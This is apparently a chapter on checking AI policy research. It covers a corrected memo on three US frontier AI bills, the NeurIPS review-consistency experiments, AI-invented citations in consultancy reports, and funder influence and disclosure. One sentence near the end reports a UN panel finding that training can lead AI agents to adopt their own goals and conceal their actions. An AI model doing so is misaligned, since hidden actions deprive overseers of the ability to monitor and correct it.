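In early December 2026 an aide to a member of the House might have asked for a comparison of the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Suppose the member wants the government itself to test advanced models. A hurried first draft could look like this:

> Congress is about to license frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of three bills and the most likely to pass because it is bipartisan. It bans automated AI research and will immediately protect the public from dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act overrides state laws. The congresswoman should cosponsor SAFE now.

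Almost every sentence claims too much:

| First draft | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "about to license frontier AI" | None of the bills is law, and only MONITOR has a full licensing system |
| "the strongest" | A journalist's judgement, which depends on what the reader wants |
| "most likely to pass" | SAFE has one Republican backer, which says little about its chances |
| "bans automated AI research" | It would let CAISI impose limits that could amount to a ban |
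| "immediately" | Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most measures only after 18 months |
| "overrides state laws" | True of the July version, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws alone |
| "cosponsor SAFE now" | It is a discussion draft, so there is no introduced bill to cosponsor |

The corrected version relies mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December. The dates come from the sponsors' news releases, as carried by Targeted News Service.

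> To: legislative aide
> Date: 4 December 2026
>
> **Decision:** Should the congresswoman back one of three frontier AI bills?
>
> **Recommendation:** She should tell the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act that she is interested, but ask for an earlier start date and money for testing before she commits.
>
> | | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Status | House; summary released 19 November, full text promised | Senate; announced 3 December | House; discussion draft released 2 December |
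> | Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
> | Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside companies |
> | Federal control | No binding safety standards; government can block dangerous models | Approval needed before release | Binding standards; government can block release |
>
> All three bills would leave stronger state laws in force.
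>
> **Reasons:** She wants the government to do the testing, and only SAFE provides for that. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI gains new capabilities. If she prefers lighter federal rules, FRONTIER suits her better. If she wants every release to need approval, MONITOR does, but she would need a House version to sponsor.
>
> **Main objection:** The government may not have enough skilled testers. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and most of SAFE would not start for 18 months. Private auditors may be ready sooner, because the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire some.
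>
> **Confidence:** We have high confidence in the status of the bills and who would do the testing, but low confidence about whether any of them will pass. We would change this advice if the sponsors refused to fund the testing, and we will update it when the full FRONTIER text appears.

The aide can act on the recommendation immediately. Beyer asked for "constructive feedback" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and changing a discussion draft is easier than amending a bill.

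The memo is not ready to send, though, because its table is based on a news article. The writer still has to find the clause in the SAFE and MONITOR texts that supports each entry, and check whether Trahan has published the full revised bill. If there is no time for that before the aide's meeting, the writer should change "high" to "moderate" and name the article in the memo.

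## Reviewing work before publication

A memo with a short deadline may get an hour of one outside reader's time. Longer work usually gets a fuller review, arranged either by the publishing organisation (internal review) or by a journal or conference (peer review). Both types can draw on equally expert reviewers, but they differ mainly in who picks the reviewers and whether anyone can stop publication.

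The conference column describes NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2021. It is based on *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The other columns describe common practice, which varies.

| | Internal review | AI conference | Policy journal | Law review edited by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | The organisation, sometimes the authors | Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers | The editor | Student editors do most of the reading themselves |
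| Are names hidden? | Often not | From both sides | Often from both sides | Practice varies |
| Can they stop publication? | Only if the organisation lets them | Yes, at that conference | Yes, in that journal | Yes, in that review |
| How long does it take? | Days to months | Four months | Several months or more | Days to weeks for an offer, then months of editing |
| What becomes public? | Sometimes the reviewers' names | The reviews of accepted papers | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

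Authors can submit a rejected paper to another venue, so a rejection is less final than it looks in the table. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

Law students edit most American law reviews. Authors usually submit to many reviews at once, and an offer from one can hurry a decision at another. The students seldom know a specialised field better than the author, but they check each footnote against its source, which many scientific journals never do. A law review article on export controls is therefore likely to quote the regulations correctly, but a specialist should still check its interpretation of them.

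### RAND's standards, and a report that colleagues reviewed

RAND has published quality standards since 1997. The current version, RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022), has six headings:

- **Engagement:** researchers talk to people who have a stake in the work.
- **Inclusion:** they treat the full range of scientific and policy views fairly.
- **Relevance:** the work is timely and someone can use it.
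- **Rigor:** the methods suit the question, and the recommendations follow from the findings.
- **Transparency:** the team reports its assumptions, data, methods, limitations and sources of support.
- **Legitimacy:** the research is ethical, independent and free of conflicts of interest.

RAND applies the standards when a project starts, while it is under way, and when the draft is ready. The early reviews matter because some faults cannot be fixed at the end. For example, a reviewer at the start of the Robot Insurgency exercises could have asked for more players with government experience, but a reviewer of the finished draft could only ask for more cautious wording.

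The standards describe good research, but they do not set the number of reviewers, decide who picks them or give them the power to block a report. Smith and colleagues thank two people, whom they call colleagues, for "valuable peer reviews" of the Robot Insurgency report, so this was internal review. The published report still contradicted itself about whether the third group included a former principal. The reviewers may have missed this, or they may have raised it and the team left it in. Readers cannot tell because the reviews are not public.

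### Making internal review stricter

Other organisations have rules that address some of these weaknesses. RTI Press' *Information and Instructions for Reviewers* requires at least two formal reviews, by experts from inside and outside the research institute RTI, but only one for a research or policy brief. One review is reasonable for a brief that condenses an already reviewed study, but risky when the brief is the only publication, since officials are more likely to read a brief than a long report.

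The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, remove reviewers' names from the comments before the authors see them. They publish the names when the report comes out, but keep the comments confidential permanently. CCST, California's science and technology council, also withholds reviewers' names until publication. Temporary anonymity lets a junior expert criticise a famous author. But the published report can list a reviewer who objected to its main conclusion, and readers will take the name as an endorsement.

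The co-chairs of the InterAcademy Council, which national science academies set up to advise international bodies, appointed the reviewers and two monitors to oversee the process. The council asked reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments were sound, not whether they agreed with the findings. This is a good instruction for policy work, where a reviewer who dislikes a recommendation for political reasons may look for a technical reason to object.

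### What the NeurIPS experiments found

Two experiments show how much peer review decisions depend on who reads a paper, even though peer review has a better reputation than internal review. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a random tenth or so of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence re-examined the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers, and did not tell the committees that a second copy existed.

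| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figure for 2021 assumes two committees that each accept papers by lottery at that year's rate of 22.7 per cent. They would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of papers. The actual committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.34. The two people who screened titles for the *Responsible AI* review reached a kappa of 0.81, but their task was much easier.

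The 2021 figure of 23 per cent also slightly understates disagreement, because 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6 per cent.

Acceptance by one committee still gives some information about how another would judge a paper. A paper had a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15 per cent chance if the other had rejected it. Honours give much less information, since the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three.

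After the 2021 decisions, the organisers asked committee leaders about the disagreements. In 48 per cent of their answers, the leaders described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had recommended for acceptance, because it considered a flaw in each one fatal.

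Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 reflected personal opinion that other reviewers did not share. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of this difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure attention more directly than quality.

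Conferences have grown much larger since then. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another leading AI conference, to simulate two committees for each paper from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true rate may be higher, because the same method estimated 21.9 per cent disagreement for the NeurIPS papers on which the real committees disagreed 26.6 per cent of the time.

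All of this evidence concerns machine learning papers. Reviewers of policy work also differ about values, so they may well agree even less, but that is a guess.

### Between internal review and peer review

Some teams post a preprint and invite comments before finalising the work. This can bring in readers no editor would have thought of. For example, forum readers spotted that the LEAP report had presented a share of panellists as a probability. However, nobody has to comment, so a lack of comments may mean only that few people read the paper.

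The preprint server arXiv used to be the easy route for such papers, but in October 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not been peer reviewed (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that many submissions had become "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule keeps those out, but good position papers must also wait for peer review, which took four months at NeurIPS and whose outcome depends partly on which committee reads the paper. A team with an urgent argument can still publish on its own website, where internal review may be the only check.

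The *International AI Safety Report* addresses the related problem of judging sources when much of the best evidence has not been peer reviewed. For the first edition, in January 2025, the writers looked beyond peer review to originality, impact, and openness about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This let them use recent preprints and company documents that a peer-review requirement would have excluded. But judging by impact favours papers that are already well known, and the writers were assessing the quality of sources they wanted to cite. As a further safeguard, a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN advised on the report, though the writers had the final say.

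### What each system catches and misses

The evidence on this is patchy, so it helps to keep it apart from what is merely plausible:

| Fault | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of method | NeurIPS committees missed flaws that a parallel committee found | Colleagues know the data better but are slower to question a method they all use |
| Errors of law | The NeurIPS experiments did not test this | Engineers will pass a misread statute that a lawyer would notice in minutes |
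| Overclaiming | The LEAP error survived until publication | Colleagues gain from a striking headline, so they object less than strangers |
| Missing viewpoints | NeurIPS committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical concerns, and only three were the same | Internal reviewers overlook people who never deal with their organisation |
| Groupthink | None of the studies here measured it | Reviewers with the same funders may share assumptions that they do not notice |

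The conjecture about groupthink matters because shared assumptions limit what extra reviewers can add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer finds half of a draft's serious flaws. Two reviewers working independently would together miss 25 per cent of them. Now suppose the two come from the same small circle, and 40 per cent of the flaws are invisible to everyone in it. Each reviewer still finds half of all the flaws, so each must find five-sixths of the visible ones. If they find those independently, together they miss 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)², or about 42 per cent of all the flaws. Ten such reviewers would still miss about 40 per cent, so the team would do better to replace one of them with an outsider.

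### AI tools and invented references

A new kind of error has got past both systems. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the rules and software that automate welfare penalties. The report cited academic reports that did not exist and a fake reference to a court decision, and misspelled the name of a judge it quoted, according to Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors*. Deloitte acknowledged using generative AI, and in October Deloitte (2025) sent the department a formal apology. CFO Dive puts the refund at more than A$97,000, or 22 per cent of the contract's value of about A$440,000.

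A corrected version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) replaced the original on 26 September. The accompanying notice describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Readers could not tell from the notice that some of the sources had never existed. A useful correction notice would list the false references and explain whether any finding had depended on them.

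Similar cases followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Canadian health report that attributed fake studies to real researchers. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases involving governments. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report about AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Looking up references may not expose invented claims like these. The simplest check is to send each organisation the sentence about it and ask whether it is correct.

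Journals have missed invented references too. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary in the American journal PNAS that stayed in print for nine months before its retraction in July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of article numbers into formatted references, and most of the dozen or so it produced could not be found in public databases. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper about biased medical algorithms for the same fault. It also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, so that paper is weaker evidence about what honest reviewers miss.

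The PNAS case matters for think tanks because formatting references looks like harmless clerical work. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, published in *AI & Society* in May 2026, invited 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks to take a survey and interviewed eight. It concluded that generative AI played a "rather insignificant role", mostly in menial tasks and in publicising finished work. The analysts worried most that careless use would lower the quality of policy proposals, and some were concerned that their organisations had no concrete rules. The survey results reflect only those who responded, and analysts may be reluctant to admit heavy use. Even if the finding is right, limiting AI to menial tasks would not have prevented what happened at PNAS.

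Few researchers have had formal training in AI tools. In a survey of members of APPAM, an American association of policy researchers, 80 per cent had taught themselves to use these tools, 16 per cent had been trained by a university or employer, and only one in five felt very confident of using AI effectively (PolicyViz, 2026).

Some organisations now have written rules on generative AI. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, does not let staff use it to draft the body text of publications, and says it will disclose any exception in the publication itself. However, the policy allows AI-generated endnotes, where invented references usually appear. Staff remain responsible for accuracy, so the policy works only if someone checks the endnotes.

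On Think Tanks' *Walking the talk* (2026) proposes a rule that would cover this gap by requiring a human researcher to check every claim, statistic and citation that AI supplies against the primary source. It asks only that each organisation agree on one rule for disclosure, and notes that some require disclosure when AI materially shapes the analysis or wording, while others limit it to internal processes. According to On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), the organisers of a Chinese symposium on think tank research issued broader principles in September 2025 that call for internal review, with outside experts "as necessary". The organisation under review therefore decides whether to involve outside experts.

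Readers can infer little about a paper's accuracy from a disclosure of AI use alone. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) describes a paper that an Iraqi think tank presents as AI-generated and human-supervised. Such a paper could have flawless references, while one whose authors used AI only for formatting could contain invented material. A more useful disclosure would be "We used a language model to format the references, and a researcher then opened every one."

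Penalties may help as well. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, their papers must pass peer review before arXiv accepts them, according to the statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

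By late November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better tools could well make them rare, but a model can still cite a real paper for something the paper does not show, and software that only confirms a reference exists will not detect that error.

### A review procedure for a team of five

Suppose that two people write a report, a third coordinates the review, a fourth checks facts and the fifth is the director. On Think Tanks describes a model in which review is mandatory and written, and the organisation decides in advance which products need it, who picks the reviewers and what criteria they use. A small team can follow that model in seven steps:

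1. **Review the plan.** Before collecting data, the authors write one page with the question, the method and the result that would change their minds. The coordinator and the fact-checker comment while the design can still change.
2. **Choose outside reviewers.** The coordinator picks two, and the authors may suggest names but not decide. One should know the method. The other should be likely to disagree and should not depend on the team's main funder. If a recommendation rests on a legal claim, one of them should be a lawyer from that jurisdiction, or the team should add a third reviewer.
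3. **Check every reference.** The fact-checker opens each source and finds the passage that supports the sentence. Suppose that five of 100 references are invented. A random check of 20 would miss all five 32 per cent of the time, while checking all 100 at three minutes each takes five hours.
4. **Redo the numbers.** The fact-checker recalculates every figure from the original data. Even Cortes and Lawrence print 43 out of 166 as 25.0 per cent, when it is 25.9.
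5. **Ask the reviewers the same questions.** Is the evidence sound? Which claim goes furthest beyond it? Whose view is missing? The coordinator removes names before passing on the answers. Anonymity won't work inside a team of five, where everyone recognises everyone's style, so the outside reviews matter most for frank criticism.
6. **Answer in writing, then decide.** The authors reply to each comment, and the coordinator decides whether the report is ready. The director can overrule a refusal, but the report must then describe the objection.
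7. **Publish a review note.** It names the reviewers who agree to it, and states which draft they read, which disagreements remain, how the team used AI and who checked the result. It also gives an address for corrections.

The coordinator's role should rotate, because two people who always review each other have a reason to be lenient. For a brief due within a week, the team can drop the second outside reviewer and shorten the written replies. It should still check every reference, since a brief has fewer of them and an official may cite one in public the next day.

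## Disclosing funders and detecting their influence

Reviewers can check a finished draft, but a funder can influence research long before anyone writes one. Funders can affect which questions get money, who gets the jobs, how researchers frame the results, and which results stay unpublished. Only the framing shows in the text, so detecting the rest takes other records:

| Route | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
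|---|---|---|
| Questions | A foundation pays for work on AI catastrophes but not on biased hiring software | Its full list of grants, and the proposals it turned down |
| Hiring | A fellowship prefers applicants who share the funder's worries | Selection criteria, and what the fellows wrote before they applied |
| Framing | A summary claims more than the data support | The summary and the data side by side, and earlier drafts |
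| Non-publication | A study with an unwelcome result never appears | A public list of studies made when they began, and the contract's terms on publication |

Leaving studies unpublished can mislead readers even if every published study is honest. Suppose a company funds ten studies of a safeguard that makes no difference, and five find by chance that it works. If the company publishes only those five, reviewers may find nothing wrong with any of them, but the published studies will all agree on a false conclusion.

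### The evidence from medicine

The best measurements of funders' influence come from medicine, where many studies address the same question and have different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

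| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones will. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show anything.

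Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so a reviewer with a checklist would have passed them. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can still affect the outcome, including the choice of question, the analysis and "spin" in the conclusions. It also quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence "definitive", which is too strong because the review itself rates the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

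Part of the gap may also be innocent, if companies mostly pay to test products they already have good reason to think will work. But this cannot explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. If 90 of 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 of 100 sponsored ones would. That pattern suggests framing, which readers can check for by comparing a paper's summary with its tables.

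### Technology and AI policy

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of the professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The Transparify project has rated think tanks' financial openness with up to five stars, giving the top rating to those whose websites show who gave how much for which project.

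Neither transparency ratings nor grant counts measure whether money changed a conclusion. A think tank could earn five stars for transparency and still write whatever its donors wanted, while a secretive one could be fair. Campaigners sometimes claim more than grant counts can support. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, states that AI companies have invested heavily to establish think tanks and "capture academia". Grant counts can support the claim about investment, but not the claim of capture, which means that the money changed what academics say.

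Repeating the Cochrane comparison for AI governance would require many studies of the same question with different funders, and agreement on which answer suits each funder. Policy reports seldom meet either condition. The medical results are a good reason to suspect bias in sponsored AI research, but they do not show how large it is.

### Philanthropic money: Open Philanthropy

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari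 Tuna. It had also given $15.5 million to RAND that spring and $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starting before its launch in 2019.

Critics told Politico that this money drew attention to speculative disasters and away from harms such as bias and lost privacy. They also saw a commercial interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Several people in the network favoured licences for advanced AI, which the critics thought would protect the leading companies from competitors.

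The people criticised gave these replies:

- Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that licensing would cost companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals.
- Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.
- RAND said that its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and CSET that it had complete discretion over its research.
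- Horizon said that it did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk, and that Congress needed more staff with technical expertise, partly to resist corporate lobbying.

Politico's evidence is strong on questions and hiring. For example, it found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity, so it suggests a preference for candidates with that interest but doesn't show that they had to hold particular beliefs. Hiring can also have effects long after a grant ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service.

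The article does not show that a funder changed a finding. The strongest defence of Open Philanthropy is that it may back people who already agree with it. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, was a prominent effective altruist with a long record of work on AI before the 2023 grants. But funding people who already agree can still change what officials read. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think catastrophe is the most important AI problem, and each of the 100 writes one paper a year on the problem they think matters most. If a funder pays 20 of the 30 to write three papers each, the share of papers on catastrophe rises from 30 per cent to 50 per cent (70 of 140), even though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher could test whether a grant changed minds by comparing what the recipients wrote before and after it.

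Fortune (2023) summarised the story as Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence". That is unfair to the fellowships, since Politico took much of its information about them from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites. A better example of secrecy is an April 2023 email in which the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott attached a plan for AI licensing, wrote that about 40 congressional staff had received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final. Nobody could have learned about the plan from funding statements in published reports.

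### Company money: the MIT Sloan ransomware paper

Framing was the main problem in a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. In the summary, they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

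The data show only how many attacks came from groups the team had labelled as AI users, whether or not a group used AI in a given attack. The paper attributes 2,272 attacks to criminal groups that use AI, exactly the total for the eight groups in its table. The result therefore depends heavily on a few labels. LockBit accounts for 815 of these attacks, and if it were not labelled an AI user, the share would fall from 81 to 52 per cent.

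The claim grew stronger as it spread. In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont then dismissed the MIT Sloan paper's findings as almost complete nonsense. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how the team had established that AI was involved, and Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing. MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

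Universities have good reason to work with security companies, which hold data on attacks that academics cannot easily get. The paper's title page listed the two authors' jobs at Safe Security, but the figure still spread for months. The connection does not prove that the company's interest caused the mistake, because a team with no commercial ties could also have confused groups with attacks. But a company that sells protection gains from a frightening number, so it has less reason to question one.

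### International bodies: the UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI also depends on donors. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. They object that the report omits the amounts and conditions of the funding and does not publish the members' declarations of interest. They add that this is "not evidence of capture".

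On 25 September 2026, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*). At least one such tie is easy to confirm. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic, and ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* puts the purchase at $1.5 million.

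The UN's acknowledgement is harder to assess because the headline quotes only one word of it, "conflicts". The UN could have admitted a failure, or it could have said that it found conflicts and dealt with them. The second reading is plausible because Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed remedies where necessary, such as members stepping aside from some decisions. Anyone citing the acknowledgement should first obtain the UN's full statement or confirmation from a second outlet.

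The UN's general defence is in the United Nations' *FAQ*. Members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. However, disclosure to the UN does not let outsiders judge the conflicts for themselves. Other bodies differ on this point:

| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Published in a searchable database |
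| EU scientific panel on AI | Should be public, under European Union (2025) rules |
| World Health Organization | Disclosed ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assessed before nomination; absent from the panel's report |

Part of the reason is political. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its rules. For the climate panel, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest.

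### Disclosure in practice

RAND is more open about its funding than many organisations. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues name eight sources of philanthropic gifts, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They also state that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

Even this statement gives no amounts, and the word "including" before the list means that there may be other donors. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so two of the eight names draw largely on the same fortune. The promise covers only findings and recommendations, so donors could honour it completely and still determine whether RAND has a centre for studying artificial general intelligence, and therefore whom it hires. The colleagues who reviewed the report also work for an organisation that depends on the same donors.

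| Publication | Donors named | Amounts | What it says about independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Robot Insurgency report | Eight | None | Donors have no influence over findings or recommendations |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) | Four | None | Members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content |
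| Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the UN panel | Two | None | The views are the authors' own |

The critics disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, discloses that it has received money from Omidyar Network. Publishing criticism of a project with the same funder is modest evidence of the site's independence.

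### What full disclosure contains

A full statement gives the amount, the period, the purpose, the funder's rights over drafts and publication, and the authors' own interests. It might read like this, with invented details:

> The Example Foundation gave us £400,000 for this project from January 2025 to June 2026, a third of our income in that period. It asked for a study of incident reporting but did not choose the researchers or the method. It saw a draft in April 2026 and could comment, but could not require changes or prevent publication. One author owns about £20,000 of shares in an AI company. We have published all three studies we began with this grant.

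The share of income matters because an organisation can more easily refuse a donor who supplies 2 per cent of its budget than one who supplies a third. The last sentence covers non-publication, which most funding statements leave out.

Authors' interests include unpaid positions. Kahl reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, also sat on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about declarations and recusals. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and the grant went to LawZero rather than to him. However, each body may check its own appointment without anyone checking the roles in combination.

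Disclosure rules also need enforcement. TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, notes that journals often fail to enforce their requirement to disclose the sponsor's role in a study.

Even perfect disclosure cannot show which studies nobody funded, and it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Readers who see a funding statement should therefore still check the work.

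### Reversing the funder's interest

One useful check is to ask whether the conclusion would survive if the funder's interest were reversed:

1. Write down what the funder would gain from the conclusion.
2. Imagine a funder who would gain from the opposite conclusion and has the same data.
3. List the definitions, comparisons and assumptions that this funder's researchers would have chosen differently.
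4. Make those changes and see what remains.

The 80 per cent figure for ransomware fails because a company that profited from playing down AI would have counted only attacks with evidence that the criminals used AI, and the published data could not support 80 per cent on that count.

The Robot Insurgency report partly passes this test. Many players observed that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and that the government might therefore need partnerships with them. That conclusion suits donors who have invested in such companies. A funder who distrusted the companies would accept the observation about talent, but might conclude that the government should hire its own experts. The case for partnerships therefore needs a separate argument.

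Sometimes the funder's interest is unclear. The UN Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of an incident at OpenAI, a competitor, but would hardly welcome a finding about training methods in general. A donor who wants governments to worry about losing control of AI would welcome both. The reader then has to run the test once for each interest. By contrast, it is obvious who benefits from industry claims about chip tracking.

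A conclusion that fails the test may still be true, but it needs support from someone with a different interest. The test also works only on existing research, so a reader can look for gaps by asking what a funder with opposite interests would have paid for and checking whether anyone has done it. For a study of AI catastrophes, for example, the missing counterpart might be a study of biased hiring software.

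## Checking whether a report's evidence supports its claims

Knowing who paid for a report is a reason to check it, but the check itself means comparing its claims with its evidence. A reader with one hour can do this in seven steps:

1. **Find the main claim (5 minutes).** Write it as one sentence with the number, the group it covers and the date.
2. **Trace it to its source (10 minutes).** Follow the footnote, and then that source's own footnotes, until they end in a measurement, a model or somebody's opinion.
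3. **Check that the source supports it (10 minutes).** Look for conditions and hedges that disappeared along the way.
4. **Find the sample or model (10 minutes).** Note how many people or cases it covers and how the researchers chose them.
5. **Look for the comparison group (5 minutes).** A result "with AI" means little without the result for similar people who had no AI.
6. **Ask what result would have changed the conclusion (5 minutes).** If no result could have, the study did not test it.
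7. **Read the best critic (15 minutes).** Choose one who quotes passages or redoes calculations, and look for a reply.

A reader can't check every citation in an hour, so they should spend the hour on the claim that the recommendation depends on. In the three disputes below, critics did much of this checking in public, and later events provide a further check.

### Open models and biological weapons

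GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that some future AI models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous essayist 1a3orn followed every citation for the claim about biological weapons.

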